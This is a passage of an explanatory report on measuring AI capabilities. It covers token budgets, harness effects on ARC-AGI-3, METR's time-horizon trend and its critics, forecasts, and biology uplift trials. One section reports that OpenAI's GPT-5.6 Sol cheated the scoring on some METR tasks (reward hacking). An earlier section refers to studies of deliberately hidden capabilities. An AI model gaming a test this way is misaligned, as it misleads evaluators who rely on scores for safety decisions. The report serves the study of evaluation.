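| SWE-bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Extra tokens raised scores on the programming tests only a little, partly because the usual token budgets for those tests were already large. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra tokens help most where a model can check its work and try again, as it can when writing an exploit, which either works or fails.

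On AISI's 71 hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measured this with g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀2, where y is the score in percent and "cap" is the largest budget. They counted a curve as having levelled off if g was below 1, meaning a gain of less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. Each model makes 355 attempts, five per task. One extra success in the second half of the budget gives a g of about 0.9, and two give about 1.9, so a model could count as "still improving" with only two late successes.

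*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, reaches a different conclusion. In its data, performance levels off past some number of tokens for models from every release period, and models trained with more compute score higher at any token budget. The two accounts are compatible if each generation of models levels off at a higher number of tokens than the last. AISI found that extra budget rarely changed results for older models but began to do so more often with models from around November 2025.

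### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 clearly shows how much a harness can change a score, though it doesn't test a dangerous skill. A model plays unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. Its score depends on how many levels it completes and how few actions it takes compared with people. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7 percent in one harness and 99.9 percent in the other. The foundation published both results on the day the model launched.

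The lower score comes from the Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The higher score comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts the record when it grows long. OpenAI offers both features to its customers.

The two scores also differ in reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts. The 62.7 percent was at the "max" setting and the 99.9 percent at "high". With both harnesses at max, the scores were 62.7 and 98.6 percent. With both at high, they were 54.8 and 99.9 percent. Changing the harness therefore raised the score by 36 or 45 points, depending on the setting. Spending more on the Standard harness did not close the gap, since its 62.7 percent result cost about $26,000 and the 99.9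 percent result cost about $19,000.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already identified the likely cause. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest part of the record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model kept having to work out the game again. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score of its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the explanation.

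Astra's 62.7 percent is the better figure for comparing models from different companies, because the Standard harness tests every model under the same conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent there. The 99.9 percent is the better guide to what Astra can do for a customer who uses OpenAI's features. In a test of a dangerous skill, the higher figure would matter more, since a malicious user would choose the harness that worked best. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent. That comparison mixed the improvement in the model with the change of harness.

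### Budget curves, plateaus and safety margins

AISI and McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to report a curve of score against budget instead of a single number. A curve shows whether the score was still rising when the test stopped and how much more budget further gains would require. Irregular's related measure, cost per success, divides the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. If an attempt costs $10 and one in 20 works, a success costs $200, so a 5 percent success rate may not be very reassuring. But a curve shows only the effect of the setting that the testers varied. Across all six effort settings in the Standard harness, Astra's best score was 62.7 percent, and nothing in those results suggested that it could reach 99.9 percent.

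AISI is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model has stopped solving harder tasks as its budget grows. This would catch tests that stop too early, but a model that has levelled off under one method can still do better under another. On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. McFadyen and colleagues then compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that shared the same total budget, and counted a question as passed if any attempt met a fixed mark. The pass rate rose from 50 to 78 percent. This method works only if someone can pick out the good answer, which is easier with a working exploit than with medical advice. On FrontierMath, however, three of the newer models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

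Searching for the best settings can produce the opposite error, a score that is too high. Suppose testers try 20 prompts on the same 40 tasks, and the model has a 50 percent chance of passing each task whatever the prompt. The best prompt will score about 65 percent by luck alone. *Best Practice*, by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include nine countries and the European Union, therefore tells evaluators to record every setting they try and to tune on different items from those they use for the final result. It suggests keeping 20 to 30 percent of the items for that result as a starting point. With 40 tasks, that leaves only 8 to 12, far too few for a precise score.

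A safety margin allows for what the testers missed. METR's example protocol includes one, and Davidson and colleagues proposed a similar "safety buffer", which would trigger protective measures before a model reached the level considered hazardous. The size of the margin is hard to choose. METR's own improvements added 8 points in 2024, and a margin of twice that would not have covered the 36-point gap between the two harnesses for Astra at max effort. The tasks were different, which adds to the difficulty, because a margin based on one set of tasks may not suit another.

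Measuring the margin as a ratio doesn't solve this. Suppose a policy set a threshold at a time horizon of 10 hours and required testers to triple any measured result. A model measured at 2 hours would pass, since tripling gives only 6. But AISI's estimate for the most capable models rose from 2 to 14 hours when only the budget changed. A tenfold margin would have flagged such a model, but it would also flag many that never come close to the threshold. Better forecasts of future gains would help. Two researchers, Eli and Joel, attempted one after Davidson and colleagues' survey, but they warned that their draft contained a lot of guesswork.

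### Upper bounds and tools that arrive after release

None of these methods puts an upper limit on the elicitation gap for an ordinary model. Greenblatt and colleagues could measure the gap exactly only because they had built models whose full capability they already knew. Statistics can limit the error due to chance. If a model fails all of 300 independent attempts, its true success rate is probably below 1 percent, but only for the same kind of task with the same harness and budget.

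Fine-tuning probably comes closest to ruling out a hidden skill. If testers have good examples and full access to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and still can't raise the score, a hidden skill is much less likely. It remains possible where good examples don't exist. Fine-tuning can also teach a model a new skill, so a higher score afterwards doesn't always mean the skill was already there. This may not matter much for a safety decision, since an attacker who can fine-tune the model could teach it the same skill.

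Tools that arrive after a model's release can overturn an earlier finding. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the Anthropic model scored 30.16 percent on ARC-AGI-3 as of 24 July. ARC Prize had tested it at only one effort setting because the testing window was short. In August, NVIDIA reported that its agent system AVO, running Claude Opus 5, had completed all 183 levels of the test's public games and scored 100 percent. AVO, which NVIDIA first used to speed up code for graphics chips, has a lasting memory and a supervisor that redirects the model when it gets stuck.

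NVIDIA cautions that the difference between the two scores doesn't measure AVO's contribution, because the effort setting, the harness and the evaluation set-up all differed. ARC Prize also used a separate set of games, which it keeps partly private. Even so, the second score showed within weeks that Claude Opus 5 could master such games, despite its earlier 30 percent.

Evaluators who find that a model lacks a dangerous skill should therefore report the test's date, budget and harness, and repeat the test when better tools appear or tokens become much cheaper. A retest is most useful while the developer can still act on the result. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add safeguards or restrict access, but it cannot recall copies of weights it has published.

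## Trend models built on task length

A retest shows what a model can do now, but developers and governments that want safeguards ready in time also need to know what models will be able to do in a year. That requires a measure that stays comparable as models improve, which fixed exams don't provide because leading suites saturate within about two years. METR instead uses the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds. By 2026, the leading models had horizons of many hours.

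### From timed people to a growth rate

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method, which has five steps.

1. METR times people on each task. The 2025 suite had 170 tasks: 66 single steps of software work that take 1 to 30 seconds, 97 tasks from a collection called HCAST that take from a minute to about 30 hours, and seven machine-learning research problems that take about eight hours each. One of the shortest tasks is to pick out which of four files is a shell script. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another. The people are contractors with an average of about five years' experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of their successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours.

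2. The model attempts each task several times in a harness. METR made about eight attempts per task at first, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and now makes six. A program scores each attempt.

3. METR fits a curve to the results: P = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)). Here t is the task's length and β is the steepness of the curve. P and σ mean the same as in the psychological-testing formula for ability and difficulty, and the logarithm of human time stands in for difficulty.

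4. METR reads the horizons off the curve. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and P is 50 percent, so h is the 50 percent horizon. The 80 percent horizon is the shorter length at which P is 80 percent.

5. METR plots the logarithm of h against each leading model's release date and fits a straight line. A straight line on this scale means that the horizon doubles at a fixed interval D. If a model has horizon h₀, the trend predicts h₀ × 2^(m/D) for a leading model released m months later.

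Kwa and colleagues found that D was about seven months between 2019 and 2025.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 illustrates how flat these curves can be. On the original suite, its horizon was 289 minutes at 50 percent and 27 minutes at 80 percent, a factor of 10.7, or 3.42 doublings. An 80 percent chance of success corresponds to β(log₂ h − log₂ t) = ln 4 = 1.39, so β is 1.39/3.42, or about 0.41 per doubling. For a 95 percent chance, the same expression must equal ln 19 = 2.94, which puts the task 7.3 doublings below 289 minutes, at about 2 minutes. The model would succeed on 43 percent of eight-hour tasks by the same formula.

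The 2-minute figure is an extrapolation. It assumes that the curve keeps its shape at success rates where a handful of failures determines the result, and a few faulty tasks could keep a model from reaching 95 percent at any task length. The same calculation gives about 7 seconds at 99 percent, but METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon. It explains in the questions and answers of *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that broken tasks and small choices of method would affect the result much more.

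Even the 50 percent horizon is easy to misread. It measures tasks by how long they take people, not how long the model works, and models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also doesn't count a collection of short tasks as one long task. It treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

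### Revisions and the ceiling of the suite

METR (2026) released version 1.1 of the measure in January. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because descriptions were confusing, scoring was faulty or models could get credit without doing the work. The suite grew to 228 tasks, and the number that take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved its tests from its own software to AISI's Inspect. The table shows how the new version changed five models' 50 percent horizons, with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

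| Model | Original suite (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) | +11% |

The new values mostly fall within the old intervals, which supports the old intervals more than the old point estimates. Estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, so the trend became steeper. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR concluded that the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, a natural result of adding tasks without a rigid rule for choosing them. The measured growth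 rate therefore depends partly on which tasks are in the suite.

The change of software had a smaller effect, which METR isolated by running the same tasks in both the old and new software. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 289 to 270 minutes and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 122 to 164, both changes well within the intervals. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in the old software, probably because its harness suited them slightly better. Engineers make a similar comparison when they replace an instrument, but few AI evaluators publish one.

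On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, the part of the curve fitting that discourages extreme values. The correction cut its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. METR had first put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at 14 hours 30 minutes, but by April the estimate was about 12 hours. The uncertainty was a much bigger problem. As *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) pointed out, the interval around the April estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy".

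The noise arises because testers need many tasks that a model fails to find the length at which it starts to fail half the time, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest, so task lengths were least well supported in the range that mattered most for new models. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, it reported a horizon of at least 16 hours and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

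In June, cheating made the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol even less certain. METR checks its runs for reward hacking, in which a model exploits the scoring instead of doing the task. Software flags suspicious runs, and several people review them before METR settles the scores. METR obtained a horizon for Sol of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not regard these figures as robust. The lowest would put Sol slightly below Opus 4.6, while the highest is about nine times as long as the longest task in the original suite. Going from 11.3 to 270 hours takes 4.6 doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months.

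Counting a cheating run as a failure ignores that the model might have been able to do the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. The clean solution is to close the loophole and run the task again. Until testers do that, the model's propensity to cheat distorts the measurement of its capability.

### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November, METR released a broader set of measurements, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covering publicly available models and the skills that could speed up AI research itself. The full title includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update estimated that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the seven-month doubling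 time in the 2025 paper.

The new tasks address two weaknesses of the old suite. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, some would take people far longer than anything in the original suite, and others are more open-ended. With longer tasks, the curve can fall again. Open-ended tasks let METR look beyond work that a program can mark, such as coding and mathematics. Developers can also train models on that kind of work by automatically rewarding correct answers.

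Models did much worse on tasks that called for judgement. In one task, they designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America reported that METR's staff found none of them useful, but press accounts differ on this point, so the exact verdict is less certain than the models' general weakness. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI testing, welcomed the more creative tasks and said the models' weakness on them did not surprise him.

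These results limit what the 3.6-month figure can predict. A developer worried about AI that automates research needs to know whether a model can both choose a good question and write the code to answer it. If the two skills improved at the same pace, the horizon would be a useful guide to both. The November results show a large gap between them, but one round of tests can't show whether the gap is growing or closing. Scoring is also slower and less certain when experts have to read each answer, and a handful of METR's researchers may share preferences that other experts don't have.

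### Cyber task lengths and the Epoch Capabilities Index

AISI uses the same method on its private hacking tasks and prefers the 80 percent horizon. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, AISI also estimated that the 80 percent horizon on METR's software tasks was doubling every 4.2 months. The newest models were ahead of the earlier trend on AISI's own tasks.

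The agreement between METR and AISI is useful because their tasks differ, but both measures depend on estimates of human time and have too few hard tasks. The slope also depends on the token budget. AISI found a 60 percent difference between its small and large budgets, so a doubling time of four months at the large budget would be about six and a half months at the small one for the same models.

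The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests and doesn't use human time. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each test, so models can be compared on one scale even if they never took the same test. Epoch scores GPT-4 at 125.8, OpenAI's o1 at 142.3, GPT-5 at 150 and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at 167. From GPT-5 to Astra, the best score rose by about 16 points a year, close to Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since September 2024. On this measure, progress sped up in 2024 and then continued at a roughly steady pace among released models.

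The trend looks different when it includes unreleased models. METR investigated Anthropic's research in the autumn of 2026 and estimated that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on that investigation, accepts that the public models alone could be consistent with one jump at Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress. A trend based on released models may therefore lag behind what developers already have, which is a serious drawback for early warning.

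Combining many tests doesn't remove a bias that they share. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics, but not on WeirdML V2, a test in which models had no external tools. It cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much where correct answers are harder to verify. METR's November results on judgement are consistent with this.

### Are the tasks and the timed people representative?

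Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the measure reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. His first reason is that the tasks are unrealistic, and he cites METR's own list of differences from real work: a program scores every task, no task involves other people or agents, few limit the resources a model can use, and few penalize mistakes.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether this matters by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty or an environment that changes during the work. Among tasks of equal length, models did worse on the messier ones. However, they improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messy ones. So within the suite, a lack of realism seems to affect how long the horizon is more than how fast it grows. But the suite contains no tasks as messy as a typical software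 job, and METR later found that scores drop substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead of relying on an automatic check.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a rougher version of the method to fields other than software, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. The similar trends suggest that exponential growth isn't peculiar to METR's tasks, but a 12-hour horizon in software doesn't imply a 12-hour horizon in, say, laboratory biology. A later version of the original paper made its scope explicit in a new title, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

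Witkin's other main complaint is that METR timed an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of people from its authors' own circles. The sample is indeed small. Kwa and colleagues had 286 successful attempts at the 104 tasks that take a minute or more, fewer than three per task on average. The choice of people also matters. When METR gave contractors some of its own programming jobs, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. If that ratio held generally, a two-hour horizon based on contractors' times would be 7 to 24 minutes based on maintainers' times. METR accepts this and advises readers to think of the person being timed as a new hire or freelancer who knows little about the project.

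*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside reanalysis, found that errors in the human times can change the estimated horizons much more than the doubling time. Carrying the uncertainty in those times through to the final results widened the intervals around the horizons by 14 percent. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every case.

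That stability follows from the logarithmic scale. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, every model's horizon shifts by the same amount on the chart and the slope stays the same. If the factor grows with task length, the slope changes. ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, though he couldn't test this without more data from METR. Their times would then understate how long those tasks take an ordinary professional, and the true growth in horizons would be faster than METR reports. The true growth would be slower if METR's estimates for long tasks that nobody has timed are too high.

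### Is 50 percent too low a bar?

Marcus wrote *Misplaced panic over AI progress* in May 2026, after METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. He and his fellow critic Ernest Davis had objected to the tasks a year earlier, but here he accepted the chart for the sake of argument and criticized what readers inferred from it. Half the attempts fail at the 50 percent horizon, and Marcus considers unreliability the central problem of current AI. He also thought talk of a "broken" graph was misplaced, because the same tasks still leave plenty of room to measure improvement at 80 percent success.

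METR replies that the 50 and 80 percent horizons have grown at very similar rates, so horizons at higher reliability should too. The figures for late 2025 fit this pattern less well. On the original suite, GPT-5 had horizons of 137 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent, while Claude Opus 4.5 had 289 and 27. The 50 percent horizon more than doubled within a few months, but the 80 percent horizon barely changed. METR's confidence intervals are too wide for two models to overturn a trend of several years, but the comparison does support Marcus's demand for the higher reliability standard. The 80 percent horizon also falls among shorter tasks, and the suite has many more of those.

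The appropriate success rate depends on the decision. A company that wants to hand work to a model without checking it needs a rate much closer to 99 percent. A model that succeeds 50 percent of the time is already dangerous in the hands of an attacker who can try repeatedly and see whether an exploit worked. But retries have limits. GPT-5 always failed on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, so retries alone would probably have raised its success rate there to about two-thirds. If every attempt had an independent 50 percent chance, at least one of five would succeed 97 percent of the time.

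Marcus adds that much of the recent progress probably came from code interpreters, automatic checks and better harnesses, not from larger models. METR chooses a suitable harness for each model, including commercial ones such as Claude Code and Codex, so its trend combines progress in models and harnesses. This mix makes the chart weaker evidence about model size but matters less for safety decisions.

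### The missing interval scale

Lewis (2026) raises a more basic difficulty in *General capability*, arguing that no scale exists on which one more unit always means the same increase in AI capability. Researchers would need such a scale to determine whether AI is improving exponentially or levelling off. Celsius is an interval scale of this kind, since one more degree always means the same amount of extra heat. Good tests can rank models, because a higher score usually means a more capable model, but the size of the gap between two scores may bear little relation to the gap in capability. For example, on a test of making scientific breakthroughs, the first success would matter far more than any later improvement in the success rate.

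Measuring tasks in hours may not avoid this problem, even though two hours are twice as long as one. Hours measure the length of the task, and nobody has shown that moving from one-hour to two-hour tasks requires as much extra ability as moving from 8-hour to 16-hour tasks. If a horizon rises from 1 hour to 2, 4, 8 and 16 at equal intervals, progress is accelerating when measured in hours but steady when measured in doublings.

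Comparing two of the scales above gives the same result. In Lee's account of METR's chart, the horizon was 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and 3 hours for GPT-5. Each doubling of the horizon corresponded to a gain of about 5 points on Epoch's index between GPT-4 and o1, but only about 3.5 points between o1 and GPT-5. The wide intervals around the horizons could explain the difference. If they don't, equal steps on at least one of the two scales represent different amounts of progress as models improve.

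METR has not answered Lewis directly. It defends its exponential trend because an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It rejects a logistic curve, which would eventually level off, because it has seen no slowdown that would let it estimate the ceiling. These are good reasons to use the exponential curve to predict the next horizon, but they don't show that the horizon measures capability on an interval scale.

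A stable trend on an imperfect scale may be enough for many safety decisions. A developer that has promised stronger safeguards at a certain horizon only needs to know when models will reach it, and the trend can be used to predict that. Lewis's objection is more damaging to broad claims that AI as a whole is accelerating, and to any threshold that experts chose only because the number looked large.

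### Forecasts and outcomes

The seven-month doubling trend has already underpredicted one result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about one hour. Doubling every seven months would give 3.3 hours a year later, but METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a lower bound of 5. The trend could have held only if the true horizon was near the top of the interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and near the bottom for Claude Opus 4.6. Doubling every four months would give 8 hours, which is well within the interval for Claude Opus 4.6.

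Kwa and colleagues also used their trend to forecast that models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. That forecast now looks too slow. If the horizon was 12 hours in February 2026, it would reach 167 hours in spring 2028 by doubling every seven months, or in spring 2027 by doubling every 3.6 months. Testers would need a suite with many month-long tasks to confirm that a model had reached it. Kwa and colleagues had noted that growth may have sped up in 2024. They were also right that an error in the level of the horizon has a limited effect on the forecast. At a doubling every seven months, a tenfold error moves the date by less than two years.

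Some forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) had seen reasonable arguments for very rapid progress in 2025, which might have meant an 8-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 arrived that month with a horizon of a little over 2 hours. Greenblatt calculated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025 up to then, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically, so progress had sped up, but without the jump he had thought possible. METR's estimate first passed 8 hours about six months after GPT-5's release, with Opus 4.6.

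*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario by the AI Futures Project, included a curve on which each doubling of task length takes less time than the one before. A reader in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025) pointed out that this curve reached an 80 percent horizon of 4 hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5 was at 25 minutes. At the end of the year, Claude Opus 4.5 was at 27 minutes, about one-ninth of the forecast. Another reader noted that the scenario called for a score of 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025, when the best was about 75 percent. OpenAI's later audit suggests that faulty tests may have lowered that score.

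Forecasts of a slowdown have done no better so far. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a post from early 2026, estimated a recent doubling time of about 3.5 months and sketched a return to seven months by the end of the year. METR's November figure of 3.6 months shows no sign of that slowdown, though a trend line fitted across many releases would be slow to reflect a recent change. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and people with strong forecasting records, also concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

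All these outcomes are test results, so a forecast that gets the horizon right can still be wrong about what it means in practice. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that models can complete. This claim rests on companies' internal figures, such as the 46 percent success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks in OpenAI's *Research acceleration*.

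## Controlled trials with human participants

Benchmarks and time horizons measure a model working alone. But in many scenarios that worry governments, a person causes harm with a model's help, and that person may ask the wrong questions, trust a wrong answer or fail at the practical work. An uplift trial measures what a person and a model achieve together. Researchers give some participants a model and others only ordinary tools, then compare the two groups.

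### How an uplift trial works

Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the model. With enough participants, the groups differ on average only in their access to the model, so a difference in results is evidence that the model caused it. The control group usually keeps ordinary internet access, because someone planning harm would have it too. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) argues for this comparison with the most easily accessible alternative. Researchers also fix the endpoint, the outcome that will count as success, before they see any results. Otherwise they could measure many outcomes and report only the one that happened to favour the model.

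Researchers often report results as a risk ratio. If 10 of 100 people succeed without a model and 20 of 100 succeed with one, the risk ratio is 2. Some studies give an odds ratio instead, which divides successes by failures in each group before comparing the groups. In this example it is (20/80)/(10/90) = 2.25. The gap between the two measures grows as success becomes more common.

An uplift trial comes closer to measuring harm than a test of the model alone, because it subtracts what people could have done without the model and accounts for how well they can use its answers. It is still a proxy, since researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon and instead choose safer tasks that need similar skills.

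Few developers had published such trials by mid-2025. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, compared seven AI companies. *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of that comparison, lists one trial for Anthropic and none for the other six companies, which include OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe the largest and longest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. All participants first took a four-hour course on using language models. The models ran without safety classifiers,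 the filters that block dangerous requests.

The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how a laboratory produces a virus from its genetic sequence. They received a goal for each task but no protocol, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

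Success meant completing all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 participants with access to AI models succeeded (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without access (6.6 percent). Hong and colleagues preregistered this endpoint. They lowered the pass mark for virus production after the laboratory work ended, but before they knew who belonged to which group.

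The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Because there were only nine successes, the data are consistent with the model reducing the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

Other outcomes tended to favour the group with models. In cell culture, 68.8 percent of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the group without models, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner and had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in cell culture was significant (79.7 against 62.5 percent). But attendance may depend on how well the work is going, so this comparison doesn't have the full benefit of random assignment.

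Hong and colleagues then pooled the five tasks in a single statistical model that accounts for differences in task difficulty and participants' skill. They estimated that AI assistance makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this post hoc analysis after low completion rates had weakened the planned one, so it is weaker evidence than a result from the original plan.

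If the statistical model is right, the true ratio has a 95 percent chance of lying in that interval and about a 2.5 percent chance of being higher. A fivefold average effect is therefore very unlikely for these models and novices. The interval includes a doubling, no effect and a slightly harmful effect. Hong and colleagues put the probability of any benefit at 85.5 percent.

For the core sequence, the same analysis gives a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If 6.6 percent of unaided novices complete the sequence, between about 4.6 and 15.5 percent would complete it with a model. A government could reasonably worry about the higher figure, which is more than double the unaided rate. The interval describes an average effect, and a more skilled or persistent user could gain more, as could anyone with a later model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a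 worst-case estimate.

### Why high test scores did not carry over to the laboratory

Models from the same period did very well on written tests. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic called the Virology Capabilities Test saturated because the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already beaten the experts' average. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found the same for most published multiple-choice tests of this kind, on which models had mostly trailed experts in early 2023.

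One possible reason for the gap is tacit skill, practical know-how that is hard to put into words. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that watching someone do the work taught them things that text didn't. However, more than half of the people without models succeeded at cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be hard because it requires tacit skill. Similarly, all eight participants in Anthropic's 2024 laboratory pilot did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet, and the pilot found no sign of uplift.

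In the molecular cloning task, participants had to choose DNA fragments and reagents, and the models often suggested wrong ones. Participants with access to models submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Better manual skills would not have fixed these errors, because the information itself was wrong. An expert might have noticed the mistakes, but a novice often can't. Written tests that score only the model's answers don't measure whether a user can tell good advice from bad.

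Novices may also have used the models poorly. Forty percent of those with access to models never uploaded an image, although the work included judging the health of cells by eye. But people who used the models more did no better in cell culture. This weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because people who were stuck may have asked more questions, which would hide a benefit.

A second study isolates this problem by leaving out the laboratory. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, had novices use models from the same period on a set of computer-based tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7 percent with models and 5.1 percent without, while experts without models scored 22.2 percent. But the models often did better alone. On LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology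 knowledge, they scored 60.5 percent, while novices using them scored 42.2 percent. So novices failed to make use of a good part of the models' ability, even with no physical work involved.

In a study by Zhang and colleagues, access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, a little more than threefold. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. The study was also small. Ten people did the written tests, alternating between working with and without models, and 47 others did the coding tasks.

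The benefit disappeared on one long design task, where participants scored 53.4 percent with models and 58.2 percent without. All participants had received the key research paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect this turned the task from finding the right literature into interpreting one paper, which left less room for the models to help. The result is uncertain because the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models refused some requests.

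The laboratory trial also had low statistical power, meaning a low chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8 percent without models and 40.4 percent with them, and a panel of specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 percent. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

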